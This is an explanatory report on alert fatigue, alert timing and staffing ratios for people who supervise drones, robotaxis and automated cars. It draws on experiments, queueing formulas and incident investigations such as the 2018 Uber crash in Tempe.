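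If real targets appear in 1 image in 1,000 and artificial ones raise the total to 1 in 100, the odds against a target fall from 999:1 to 99:1. Under the threshold formula, an operator who adjusts fully will then report a target on about a tenth as much evidence as before. This is useful if a missed target is much worse than a false report, but the extra reports will need checking.

Scheduled work is less likely to make supervisors distrust alerts, because it adds no false warnings. A supervisor could inspect one drone's battery history every half hour, or review a real decision that the automation would otherwise have made alone. Short interruptions helped in the early vigilance experiments, but the drone trials have not shown that scheduled checks speed up the response to a rare alert.

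### Is there a best rate of alerts?

The experiments do not establish that a moderate rate of alerts is best, even though too many wear people out and too few leave them bored. Kelley and colleagues compared only two rates, and the lower was still 240 events an hour. Operators in the MIT research had far less to do, yet *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control of networked unmanned vehicles* found that performance did not necessarily suffer.

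To find a best alert rate, researchers would have to vary the number of alerts widely while keeping the share of true alerts and the operators' other work constant. They would also need sessions long enough to include several true alerts at the lowest rate. None of these experiments did this.

The evidence indicates that frequent alerts and long silences cause separate harms. Frequent alerts interrupt other work and, when most are false, give people reason to ignore them. Long silences leave people with little to do and little reason to check. More alerts can keep a supervisor involved, but so can other useful work. People may also ignore rare alerts if most are false. A supervisor who gets one battery warning a week, and nearly always finds it false, can stop paying attention between warnings and also learn to ignore them.

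## How many vehicles can one person watch?

A supervisor who gets one battery warning a week from a single drone would get about three a day from twenty drones. Giving people more vehicles shortens the long silences and saves wages, but it also adds alerts that the same person has to handle. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a study from Coventry University, reports that published estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from 2 to 12. It attributes much of the disagreement to earlier experiments in which people both watched vehicles and helped them, since the help could be quick in one experiment and slow in another.

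### Why waits grow before the operator is fully busy

Utilisation is the share of an operator's time taken up by handling alerts and requests. It depends on the number of vehicles, n, the average time needed to handle a request, s, and the average time between requests from one vehicle, T:

U = n × s / T

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) provides realistic numbers from the Coventry experiment. Each simulated car made a stop that might need human help about once every 10 minutes, and these stops lasted 51 seconds on average. If each stop occupied an operator from start to finish, one car would take up 51 of every 600 seconds, or 8.5% of the operator's time. Eight cars would take up 68%, and twelve would take up 102%.

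With eight cars, the operator is free for almost a third of the time, yet cars still have to wait. Requests come at irregular intervals, so two or three may arrive within a minute, and the operator can clear the backlog only in time that would otherwise be spare. If requests arrive at random and one person handles them in turn, a standard result from queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average wait before help begins:

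W = s × [U / (1 − U)] × [(1 + v²) / 2]

Here v is the standard deviation of the handling time divided by its average, about 0.53 for the Coventry stops. The formula divides by the operator's spare time, 1 − U, so the wait climbs steeply as that time runs out.

| Cars | Utilisation | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 17 seconds |
| 6 | 51% | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 68% | 69 seconds |
| 10 | 85% | 3 minutes |
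| 11 | 93.5% | 8 minutes |
| 12 | 102% | Grows without limit |

Going from eight cars to ten adds a quarter to the work but makes the wait almost three times as long.

The formula overestimates the wait for a small fleet because it assumes that requests keep coming at the same rate however many cars are waiting. A stopped car does not run into new problems, so requests slow down as more cars wait. A calculation that allows for this, with somewhat more variable handling times, gives an average wait of about 45 seconds with eight cars and 104 seconds with twelve. But the queue stays that short only because so many cars have stopped. At any moment, an average of about two and a half of the twelve would be waiting for help or receiving it.

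An older rule of thumb, the fan-out model, leaves out waiting. It divides the time a robot can safely be left alone by the time each intervention takes, then adds one. The Coventry figures would give 600/51 + 1, or about 13 cars. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which the number of vehicles fell by 36% to 67% once the model included delays from queueing, working out what is happening after switching vehicles, and taking corrective action. A similar reduction here would leave four to eight cars.

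False alerts take time to check. At the strictest setting in the earlier table, Sezgin's drone fault detector gave 7.5 false alarms an hour. If each takes 20 seconds to check, false alarms alone use 4% of a supervisor's time for one drone and 83% for twenty. At a looser setting, with 18.2 false alarms an hour, twenty drones would need slightly more than two people working without a pause. A lone supervisor would have to skip or rush some checks, however much they trusted the detector. In a response log, the skipped or rushed checks would look just like a cry-wolf effect, but the remedy would be fewer alerts or more staff.

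### Watching three to nine cars

In the Coventry study, 24 people each watched three, five, seven and nine simulated cars in separate 15-minute trials. The cars' video feeds shared a 50-inch screen. Participants looked for cars that were stuck or were no longer driving themselves, and assigned each one to an imaginary second operator. They were free as soon as they had decided, and their real utilisation was well below the percentages in the table.

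Participants understood the situation best with five cars and monitored best with five to seven. They could monitor nine for a short time without doing significantly worse. With only three cars, they tended to micromanage, misjudging harmless stops and handing over cars that needed no help. They may have been looking for something to do, like the participants in the four-hour drone simulations who made extra work for themselves.

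Fifteen minutes is too short to show whether someone could watch seven cars for a whole shift. The result also applies only to people who can pass every problem to a colleague. If they had to solve each problem themselves, at 51 seconds each, seven cars would take up about 60% of their time.

Bogg and Birrell also used the experiment to test an alert. Each video had a coloured border, a text message explaining why the car had stopped, and a timer showing how long it had been stationary. After 10 seconds, the border turned amber. In the last event of each trial, the researchers left the border unchanged on one car that stayed still for much longer. Half of these events were meant to prompt an intervention, and half were harmless stops that participants should have ignored.

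Participants intervened more often without the amber border, whether or not the car needed help. The researchers had expected them to miss more problems without it. For harmless stops, the difference was statistically significant (Z = −3.17, p = 0.002), and the effect size r (Z divided by the square root of the sample size) was about 0.65, which is large by the usual conventions. For stops meant to prompt an intervention, r was about 0.58. These values reflect how consistently participants changed their behaviour, not how many interventions the alert prevented.

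The alert therefore reduced both needless and wanted interventions. Its meaning may explain both effects. The researchers had told participants that amber meant a car had stopped but would probably move again soon, so it worked partly as reassurance. Green meant that the car was not stationary, so if the border stayed green while the video showed a stopped car, participants had good reason to suspect a fault. The experiment may therefore have compared a correct status display with a wrong one, rather than an alert with no alert. The altered event also always came at the end of a trial, when participants may have behaved differently anyway.

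The timer was present throughout the experiment, which did not test its effect. Many participants said it helped them decide, but it may also have encouraged them to intervene. They were more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (r = 0.83 across events). Over half of all unnecessary interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out. These stops averaged 45 seconds, and participants could not tell whether boarding was going normally.

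The text messages influenced participants more than the border did. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the message was a request for help, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it was not. An operator who follows messages this closely can supervise more cars, but will also tend to repeat the software's mistakes about when help is needed.

### From two drones to seventeen

Automation can help one person handle a second drone by taking over part of the work. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated missions with one drone and with two. Some pilots had no automation, some heard an alert when an onboard system failed, and some had an autopilot. Both aids improved performance. The alerts helped pilots monitor the systems and complete their missions, while the autopilot also helped them search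 for targets.

A supervisor who only monitors the condition of drones can handle far more drones. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, improved a display in stages and tested each version on the same five military drone operators, who had four to seven years of experience. At first, the operators looked at one drone at a time and compared 13 readings with a paper checklist. Each drone took five minutes to check, so a round of five took 25 minutes.

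| Display | Drones supervised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen, limits on paper | 5 | Operators noticed route deviations after 3 minutes and took 13 minutes to find the source of a fault |
| Each reading marked as normal, warning or fault, with all drones on one screen | 5, then 10 | Operators noticed most faults within about 5 seconds, but route deviations still took 3 minutes |
| Readings combined into four groups per drone | 10, rising to 20 | Operators felt they were losing control after the 17th drone |
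| One icon per drone on the map, plus an alert for route deviations | 15 to 17 | Operators noticed route deviations after 5 seconds |
| Graphs of how each reading had changed | Up to 10 | Operators found the source of a fault within 5 minutes in 95% of cases |

The fall from three minutes to five seconds came when the researchers added the route alert and the single icons together, so their effects cannot be separated. The alert is the more likely cause, since it announced the event that operators had been slow to notice. Practice may also have helped, because the same five people used each version in turn, with at least a month between tests.

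As the last row shows, the graphs helped operators diagnose faults, but the operators then spent more time on each fault and could supervise only about ten drones. A manager who considers only how fast operators notice alerts would choose the version with 15 to 17 drones, even though its operators took an average of 13 minutes to find out what was wrong. The right choice depends on whether the supervisor must diagnose the fault or can just order the drone to land.

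Porat and colleagues conclude that one experienced operator can monitor the health of up to 15 drones. The number was much smaller when operators also had to use the cameras. In a second study, which used four-minute scenarios, ten experienced operators kept a moving vehicle locked in view 42% of the time with two linked drones, compared with 31% with one. When they had to watch a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones, seven of the ten gave up before the end. In a later test with four drones, some operators ignored one of the video feeds.

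Bahodi and colleagues, at Aalborg University in Denmark, tested how much an explicit alert helps people with no experience. They recruited 22 people, mostly students, but excluded one from the analysis who chose to watch the robots without ever helping. Participants monitored three or six simulated robots on a map, with and without a warning icon in a list beside the map. Every five seconds, a robot began to stray from its path. If the participant didn't redirect it within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped completely.

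When participants had the warnings, they redirected a straying robot about 2.1 seconds sooner with six robots and about 1.0 second sooner with three. In the six-robot condition, the warnings also reduced the median number of robots that stopped completely from two to zero.

The total number of problems was the same with six robots as with three, but participants had more places to look for them. Alerts saved about twice as much time with six robots, which suggests that they help mainly by removing the search. They cannot shorten the repair itself, so they help less when an operator spends most of their time solving problems.

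The experiment is a poor guide to longer work. Each condition lasted two and a half minutes, and every warning marked a robot that really had left its path. Some of these robots would have corrected themselves, but participants had a reason to step in at once because they earned points for keeping robots on course. The study does not show how they would have responded after an hour of warnings about robots that usually recovered by themselves.

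### Seventy assistants for 3,000 robotaxis

Remote assistants who only respond to requests can serve many more vehicles than people who watch screens. By Waymo's figures, about 70 assistants are on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If every assistant were busy all the time, the average vehicle could receive at most 84 seconds of help per hour. At the Coventry rate of 51 seconds every 10 minutes, 3,000 vehicles would keep 255 people constantly busy.

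Not all of the cars are on the road at once, so the same calculation is also useful for trips. In its reply to Senator Markey, Waymo said it provides more than 400,000 paid trips and drives more than 4 million autonomous miles a week. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which allows at most 106 seconds of help per paid trip, or about 11 seconds per mile.

These are upper limits on help time, and they don't show how often the cars send requests. According to the company's letter, a typical interaction lasts only seconds. If each request took 15 seconds and assistants were busy half the time, the average car could send almost three an hour. If each request took five seconds, it could send eight.

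Sharing requests among operators also keeps waits short. Suppose ten operators are each assigned ten of the Coventry cars. They are busy 85% of the time, and a car waits about three minutes for help. If they share all 100 cars instead, they are just as busy, but the average wait falls to roughly 12 seconds because a car waits only when all ten operators are occupied.

Pooling works less well when many cars need help for the same reason. In December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars could treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked an assistant for confirmation first. On the Saturday of the outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the surge in requests created a backlog that delayed responses and added to congestion. If a pool of assistants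 is normally busy 40% of the time and requests triple, the work would take 120% of their time, and the queue would grow until requests slowed down.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services during the blackout. One ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, so remote staff's response times matter even if a waiting car is safely stationary. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so they would need fewer confirmations. This should reduce the staff's workload more reliably than urging them to answer faster.

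Other companies describe different ways to deal with overload. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that the company's driverless trucks must remain safe even if nobody answers a request, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told the senator that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, will add staff, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis is especially useful in a blackout, when every centre may be busy at once.

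All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their assistants intervene. Waymo also treated its operator-to-vehicle ratios, operating manuals and detailed incident logs as confidential, and it declined to give San Francisco officials the ratio of remote operators to cars. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but it gave no total, so the number of interactions involving such obstacles could still have risen.

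Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an assistant answers. The number still matters for alert fatigue, because an assistant who starts reading a question that then disappears has lost time and learned that many questions don't need an answer. To judge how serious this is, outsiders would need to know how many requests each assistant opens per hour, what share of those the cars resolve before the assistant answers, and how long the assistant spends on the rest.

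### One question about a school bus

A remote assistant's answer can be decisive even when the car's software keeps control. NTSB's preliminary report on the Waymo case mentioned earlier, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the incident in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026.

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

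The car had stopped correctly before anyone advised it, so the human check turned a safe decision into an unsafe one. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but that offered little protection here because the question was about a fact the software could not determine with confidence, so it had no better evidence for overruling the assistant.

Alert fatigue may explain the wrong answer. Someone who has confirmed dozens of harmless scenes may glance at the next image and reply from habit. But the assistant may also have had a poor view of the bus or misunderstood what counted as an active signal. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Investigators could test the fatigue explanation by checking how many requests the assistant had handled that morning, how many similar questions had needed a "No", and how long this answer took compared with the assistant's other answers.

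Waymo measures its assistants by their handling time as well as their accuracy. Handling time is useful for planning staff numbers, but making it a personal target could reward the quick, careless answers that a fatigued assistant gives.

### What the rules allow

US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, prohibit one person from piloting more than one drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA is preparing a separate rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments*, the proposed version would make an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and compliance, while flight coordinators would directly oversee the aircraft where needed. Both would need training but not a remote pilot certificate.

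The FAA sent the final Part 108 rule for White House review on July 10, 2026, without making its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still under review on December 3 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the FAA publishes it, companies that want one person to supervise several drones need individual permissions.

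In the European Union, flights beyond the pilot's sight generally need authorisation based on a risk assessment of each operation. As part of this, the company has to justify the number of drones per person to the national authority. This suits the evidence better than a single limit would, because experienced operators in one study could monitor the health of 15 drones, while most of those in another could not cope with the cameras on three. It works only if the company can show how often its drones need attention and how long each alert takes to resolve.

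## When should an alert come?

Even a supervisor watching only a few drones can lose one if the battery warning sounds too late for the drone to reach a landing site. An earlier warning leaves more time, but it depends on a prediction, and predictions about the next five minutes are wrong more often than those about the next five seconds.

### Early alerts and late alerts

*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) describes the trade-off between early and accurate cockpit alerts about other aircraft. The software projects both flight paths, but wind, turbulence or a deliberate turn by either pilot can make the projection wrong. An alert based on a projection only an instant ahead could be right every time, but it would sound too late for the pilot to turn away and avoid a collision.

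The shortest useful warning depends on the person as well as the vehicle. Suppose a car travels at speed v, and its driver takes r seconds to respond and then brakes with a steady deceleration a. The car covers a distance of vr + v²/2a before it stops. Dividing by the speed gives the latest moment for a useful warning, in seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle:

t = r + v / 2a

At 50 km/h and a deceleration of 7 m/s², the braking term is 1 second, so a driver who responds in 1 second needs 2 seconds of warning, and one who responds in 2.7 seconds needs 3.7 seconds.

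Suppose that of every 1,000 pedestrians who walk towards the kerb ahead of a car, 50 reach it without slowing down and 10 step into the road.

| The alert sounds when a pedestrian | Time before the car arrives | Alerts | Alerts that are true | Early enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks towards the kerb | 4 s | 1,000 | 1% | Both drivers |
| Reaches the kerb without slowing | 2.5 s | 50 | 20% | Only the faster driver |
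| Steps into the road | 1 s | 10 | 100% | Neither driver |

To help the slower driver, alerts have to come so early that 99 in 100 are false. If false alerts make drivers respond more slowly, designers have to sound the alerts even earlier. More of them will then be false, which can slow drivers further.

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite a simulator study in which drivers had little trust in late collision warnings, which sounded after they had started braking, and complied with them poorly. Song and Wolfe also point out that an early warning might draw the driver's attention to the wrong person or vehicle on a crowded street, where several could become hazards but most never will.

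### From the chime to the steering wheel

After a takeover request, the driver has to notice it, look at the road, understand what is happening, decide what to do, get their hands and feet into position, and steer or brake. These steps can overlap. For example, a driver may reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong.

Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Steering or braking commonly counts as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) prefer this measure to the time at which drivers put their hands back on the wheel. Hand movements are partly reflexive and take about as long in difficult situations as in easy ones,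 so they reveal little about whether a driver has understood the situation.

The largest analysis of takeover times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). It covers 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. To find out why, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

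| Difference between the conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 s |

The time budget is the time between the request and when the automation reaches its limit, such as a collision or the end of the road markings. It has a large effect because drivers don't always respond as fast as they can. With time to spare, they check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took control after an average of 19.8 seconds.

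Extra warning time is therefore split between a slower response and a longer manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues report average takeover times from an earlier review for the four most common time budgets:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left to steer or brake |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Increasing the time budget from 3 to 7 seconds gives drivers four more seconds, but they take about two seconds longer to respond. A designer who compared these budgets only by reaction time would choose the one that leaves drivers the least time to avoid a crash.

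Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers who had been reading took over in 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 1 driver in 20 would have needed more than 7 seconds, and about 1 in 125 more than 10. These drivers were not in a hurry and would probably have been faster in an emergency. However, Zhang and colleagues note that published averages leave out drivers who never respond.

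Published response times may also be shorter than those of ordinary drivers because the participants had practice. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, and people responded a second faster the second time. An owner who gets their first alert to take over after six months has had no such practice. Nearly all of the experiments also took place in simulators, where a slow response cannot injure anyone.

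### Why a fast response can be a poor one

A driver can respond quickly by skipping safety checks. Someone who brakes hard at the chime without checking the mirror may be hit from behind, and someone who swerves at once may hit a car in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers with little time to respond or high mental workload reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

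*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), by the same three researchers as the review, examines what drivers do with the time left after they take control. In the study, 57 people drove a simulated motorway at 100 km/h while doing a memory task. Each driver faced nine takeover requests, each coming 7 seconds before the car would have reached a crash that blocked the lane. The driver had to move into the next lane, pass the crash and move back.

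Seven seconds was enough time for drivers in this experiment to take over without crashing, but not always enough to do so smoothly. In heavier traffic, they braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision and felt more at risk. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

Takeovers went best when drivers had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking control. Drivers who completed the evasive manoeuvre in less than a second tended to rush it or overreact. The researchers suggest that this margin may be the best, and that more time would add little.

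The evidence for that margin is weak because every driver had the same 7-second budget. Drivers had 5 or 6 seconds left only if they took over within a second or two, so they may have done better because they were more skilful or because the traffic was light. The experiment also could not show whether performance levels off or gets worse with budgets longer than 7 seconds.

After each takeover, drivers said how much more or less time they would have liked. The slower their response, the longer the budget they wanted:

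Preferred budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × takeover time

By this formula, a driver who takes 2 seconds to respond would like a budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who takes 5 seconds would like about 10.4. The researchers propose that cars predict each driver's takeover time and add 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The average error in matching drivers' preferences was 13% smaller with this method than with a fixed 7 seconds.

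The proposal needs more work before a carmaker could use it. Its margin drops suddenly, so a driver predicted to take over in 3 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while a slower driver predicted to take 3.5 seconds would get only 8.8. Drivers never experienced the adjusted budgets, and asking for more time had no downside for them. On a real road, more time might mean more unnecessary requests, because the car would have to predict trouble further ahead.

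Drivers can also mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm. In their review, Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows and then get worse once it is much longer than drivers need. One explanation is that a driver who looks up and sees an empty road may think the request is false and ignore it. Liang and colleagues present this as a general pattern and do not report how many seconds the time budget must be before takeovers get worse.

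Asking the driver in two stages, first to get ready and later to take over, could reduce this problem. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers preferred a gap of 7 seconds between the two stages. With a 9-second gap, they paid more attention to their other task.

### Warnings half a second early

A driver who is already watching the road needs much less notice than one who is reading. Song and Wolfe tested how small differences in alert timing affect attentive drivers. In their first experiment, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips of up to five seconds, each containing a hazard that called for an immediate response. They pressed a key to show whether the hazard was on the left or the right. In some clips, three short beeps sounded 500 or 250 milliseconds before the first visible sign of a collision, at the same moment as that sign, or 100 milliseconds after it.

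All of these warnings, even the late one, made people faster than no warning did. Participants located the hazard an average of 77 milliseconds after it began when the beeps came half a second early, and 289 milliseconds after it began when the beeps started at the same time as the hazard. The earliest warning saved about 400 milliseconds compared with no warning. A car at 50 km/h travels about 5.6 metres in that time.

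A response after 77 milliseconds is too fast to be a reaction to the hazard itself. Participants were probably using earlier clues, such as a car waiting at a junction, and the beeps prompted them to commit to an answer. Accuracy fell by only about three percentage points with the earliest warning and stayed above 90%. However, every clip contained a hazard, so warnings could be badly timed or missing, but never false.

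The second experiment added false alarms. Another 48 drivers watched 200 clips, half of which contained a hazard, and pressed a key as soon as they detected one. A warning beep sounded in 100 of the clips, at the start of the hazard if there was one. In one group 80 of the 100 warnings were true, while in the other 50 were, so the beeps gave that group no information about whether a hazard was present.

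The warnings did not measurably help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately. A statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect by about 12 to 1 for speed and 19 to 1 for accuracy.

Ignoring the beeps made sense when only half of them were correct, but it is harder to explain when 80% were. Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a limited number of false alarms in one session. Even the group with the more accurate warnings heard at least 20 false alarms, compared with eight or fewer in some simulator studies where imperfect warnings worked. Participants may also have distrusted the warnings because they knew they were in a psychology experiment, or become so used to the beeps that they ignored them. But they cannot have become completely used to them, because the beeps still made them answer faster after clips with no hazard.

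Another explanation is that people didn't need the warnings. They were watching short clips with nothing else to do, and they located about 93% of hazards correctly. A beep that didn't indicate where the hazard was added little to what they could already see. A driver looking at a phone could gain much more from the same sound.

The two experiments do not prove that false alarms made the warnings useless, because hazards were also less common in the second experiment and participants had to decide whether there was one at all. They took an average of 1.67 seconds to respond, compared with 0.28 seconds for the equivalent warnings in the first experiment. Song and Wolfe also did not test early warnings combined with false alarms, although making a system warn earlier usually produces false alarms too.

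### One second in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software was driving, with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

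| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, and an attentive driver would now normally be looking towards the pedestrian |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
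| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause without alerting the driver |
| 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds, and the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turns the wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

Uber had added the pause because it worried that a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the safety driver was supposed to take control. Persistence settings in a drone's fault detector also reduce false alarms by delaying the alert, but Uber's pause delayed the car's emergency braking as well.

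Without the pause, the alert would have sounded 1.2 seconds before impact instead of 0.2, but 1.2 seconds is less than half the average takeover time in the experiments. The safety driver also looked up at almost the moment the earlier alert would have sounded. A delay before the pause did more harm. Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

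The limits on braking would have reduced the benefit of removing the pause. Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking within these limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph. The software was also designed not to brake hard if it could not prevent the crash, even though a slower impact might have been less severe.

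The car, a Volvo, came with automatic braking and a collision warning that could have alerted the safety driver earlier. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. By the formula above, the driver would then have had about 1.4 seconds to respond and still stop in time with the hardest braking the road allowed. The automatic braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. Even without any response from the driver, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of the pedestrian's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

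The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and prevent the crash.

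The board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cameras that recorded its drivers but rarely reviewed the video, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the drug-impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. In a separate finding, the board said that the braking design had increased the risks of testing on public roads.

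The evidence from the crash points to complacency rather than alert fatigue. About 19 minutes before the crash, the safety driver took control three seconds after an alert that the automation was disengaging. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and nothing in the report suggests that frequent false alerts had led her to ignore the car's warnings.

Uber later removed the pause and allowed its software to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash. It also kept Volvo's safety systems switched on and put a second person back in the car. The company reported no increase in false emergency braking, but it was testing at up to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. At lower speeds, the software has more time to check a hazard before acting, so the result does not show that the pause was unnecessary at 45 mph.

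### Which alerts can wait for a break?

Many alerts concern events that are minutes away. For example, Uber's test cars sounded an alert before leaving the area the company had mapped, but a sensor failure triggered an alert only when the automation disengaged. When software can predict a handover, it can time the alert, for example by waiting until the person has finished what they are doing.

According to Colcombe, an alert disrupts people's work even after they have dealt with it, because they have to work out where they were in their earlier task. This happens even if they only checked the alert. A sound can add to the disruption by immediately drawing attention away from the other task.

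An alert should disrupt work less if it comes at a natural break, such as after a drone operator has labelled one target and before the next image opens, because the operator has less unfinished work to remember. For example, if returning to work takes 15 seconds after an alert in the middle of a task but 5 seconds after one at a break, an operator who gets 18 alerts an hour would save three minutes an hour by receiving them all at breaks.

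The experiments on drone operators and pilots support this idea only indirectly. In the eye-tracking study, busy pilots responded slowly, which suggests that they were reluctant to leave a demanding task, but the researchers did not test whether holding an alert until the task was finished would have worked better. Colcombe's experiments varied an alert's threshold, form and number of levels, but not whether it arrived at a break. It is therefore unknown how much holding alerts until a break would help people who supervise vehicles.

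Whether an alert can safely wait depends on how much spare time there is:

Spare time = time until harm − time to respond − time to fix the problem

If a drone has 10 minutes of battery left, the nearest landing site is 4 minutes away, and a slow supervisor might take 1 minute to respond, the warning can wait up to 5 minutes. If the landing site is 9 minutes away, the warning cannot wait. The calculation should use a slow supervisor's response time, because an average would leave too little time in about half of all cases.

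| Alert | How long it can wait |
|---|---|
| An obstacle is in the vehicle's path | It cannot wait |
| A battery is low, with 5 minutes to spare | Until the current task ends, but no longer than 5 minutes |
| The car will leave its mapped area in 10 minutes | Until a break in the next few minutes |
| A stopped robotaxi needs to know whether a lane is closed | Briefly if it is parked safely, but not if it is blocking an ambulance |
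| A camera needs cleaning before the next flight | Until the drone has landed |

Some held alerts will turn out to be unnecessary because a cold battery may recover or a stopped car may move off. The Coventry display applied this principle by waiting 10 seconds before marking a stationary car in amber.

Holding alerts also creates risks. The estimate of spare time may be wrong, particularly if the same faulty sensor produced both the warning and the estimate. Several held alerts may arrive together at the next break, but the supervisor can deal with only one at a time. Each alert therefore needs a deadline at which it sounds whatever the supervisor is doing, and that deadline has to allow for the time needed to handle the alerts ahead of it. If three held battery warnings each take a minute to resolve, the last one has to sound at least two minutes earlier than it would on its own.

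## What do repeated attention reminders do to drivers?

A driver can get hundreds of attention reminders in a month without a single emergency, because the car issues them in response to the driver's behaviour, not to hazards. Researchers can therefore use them to study how people respond to very frequent alerts on real roads over several weeks, which the laboratory experiments could not show.

### How a car judges attention

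A car infers attention from the driver's hands or eyes. A torque sensor measures the turning force on the steering wheel, a touch sensor detects contact with the rim, and a camera tracks the head or eyes. As Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, point out, no system on the market can tell what a driver is thinking. Each sensor makes its own kinds of error:

| Sensor | Example of a false reminder | Example of a miss |
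|---|---|---|
| Torque | The driver watches the road with a hand resting still on the wheel | The driver reads a phone and nudges the wheel with a knee |
| Touch | The driver watches the road with both hands off the wheel | The driver reads a phone with one hand on the wheel |
| Camera | Sunglasses hide eyes that are on the road | The driver faces the road but is thinking about something else |

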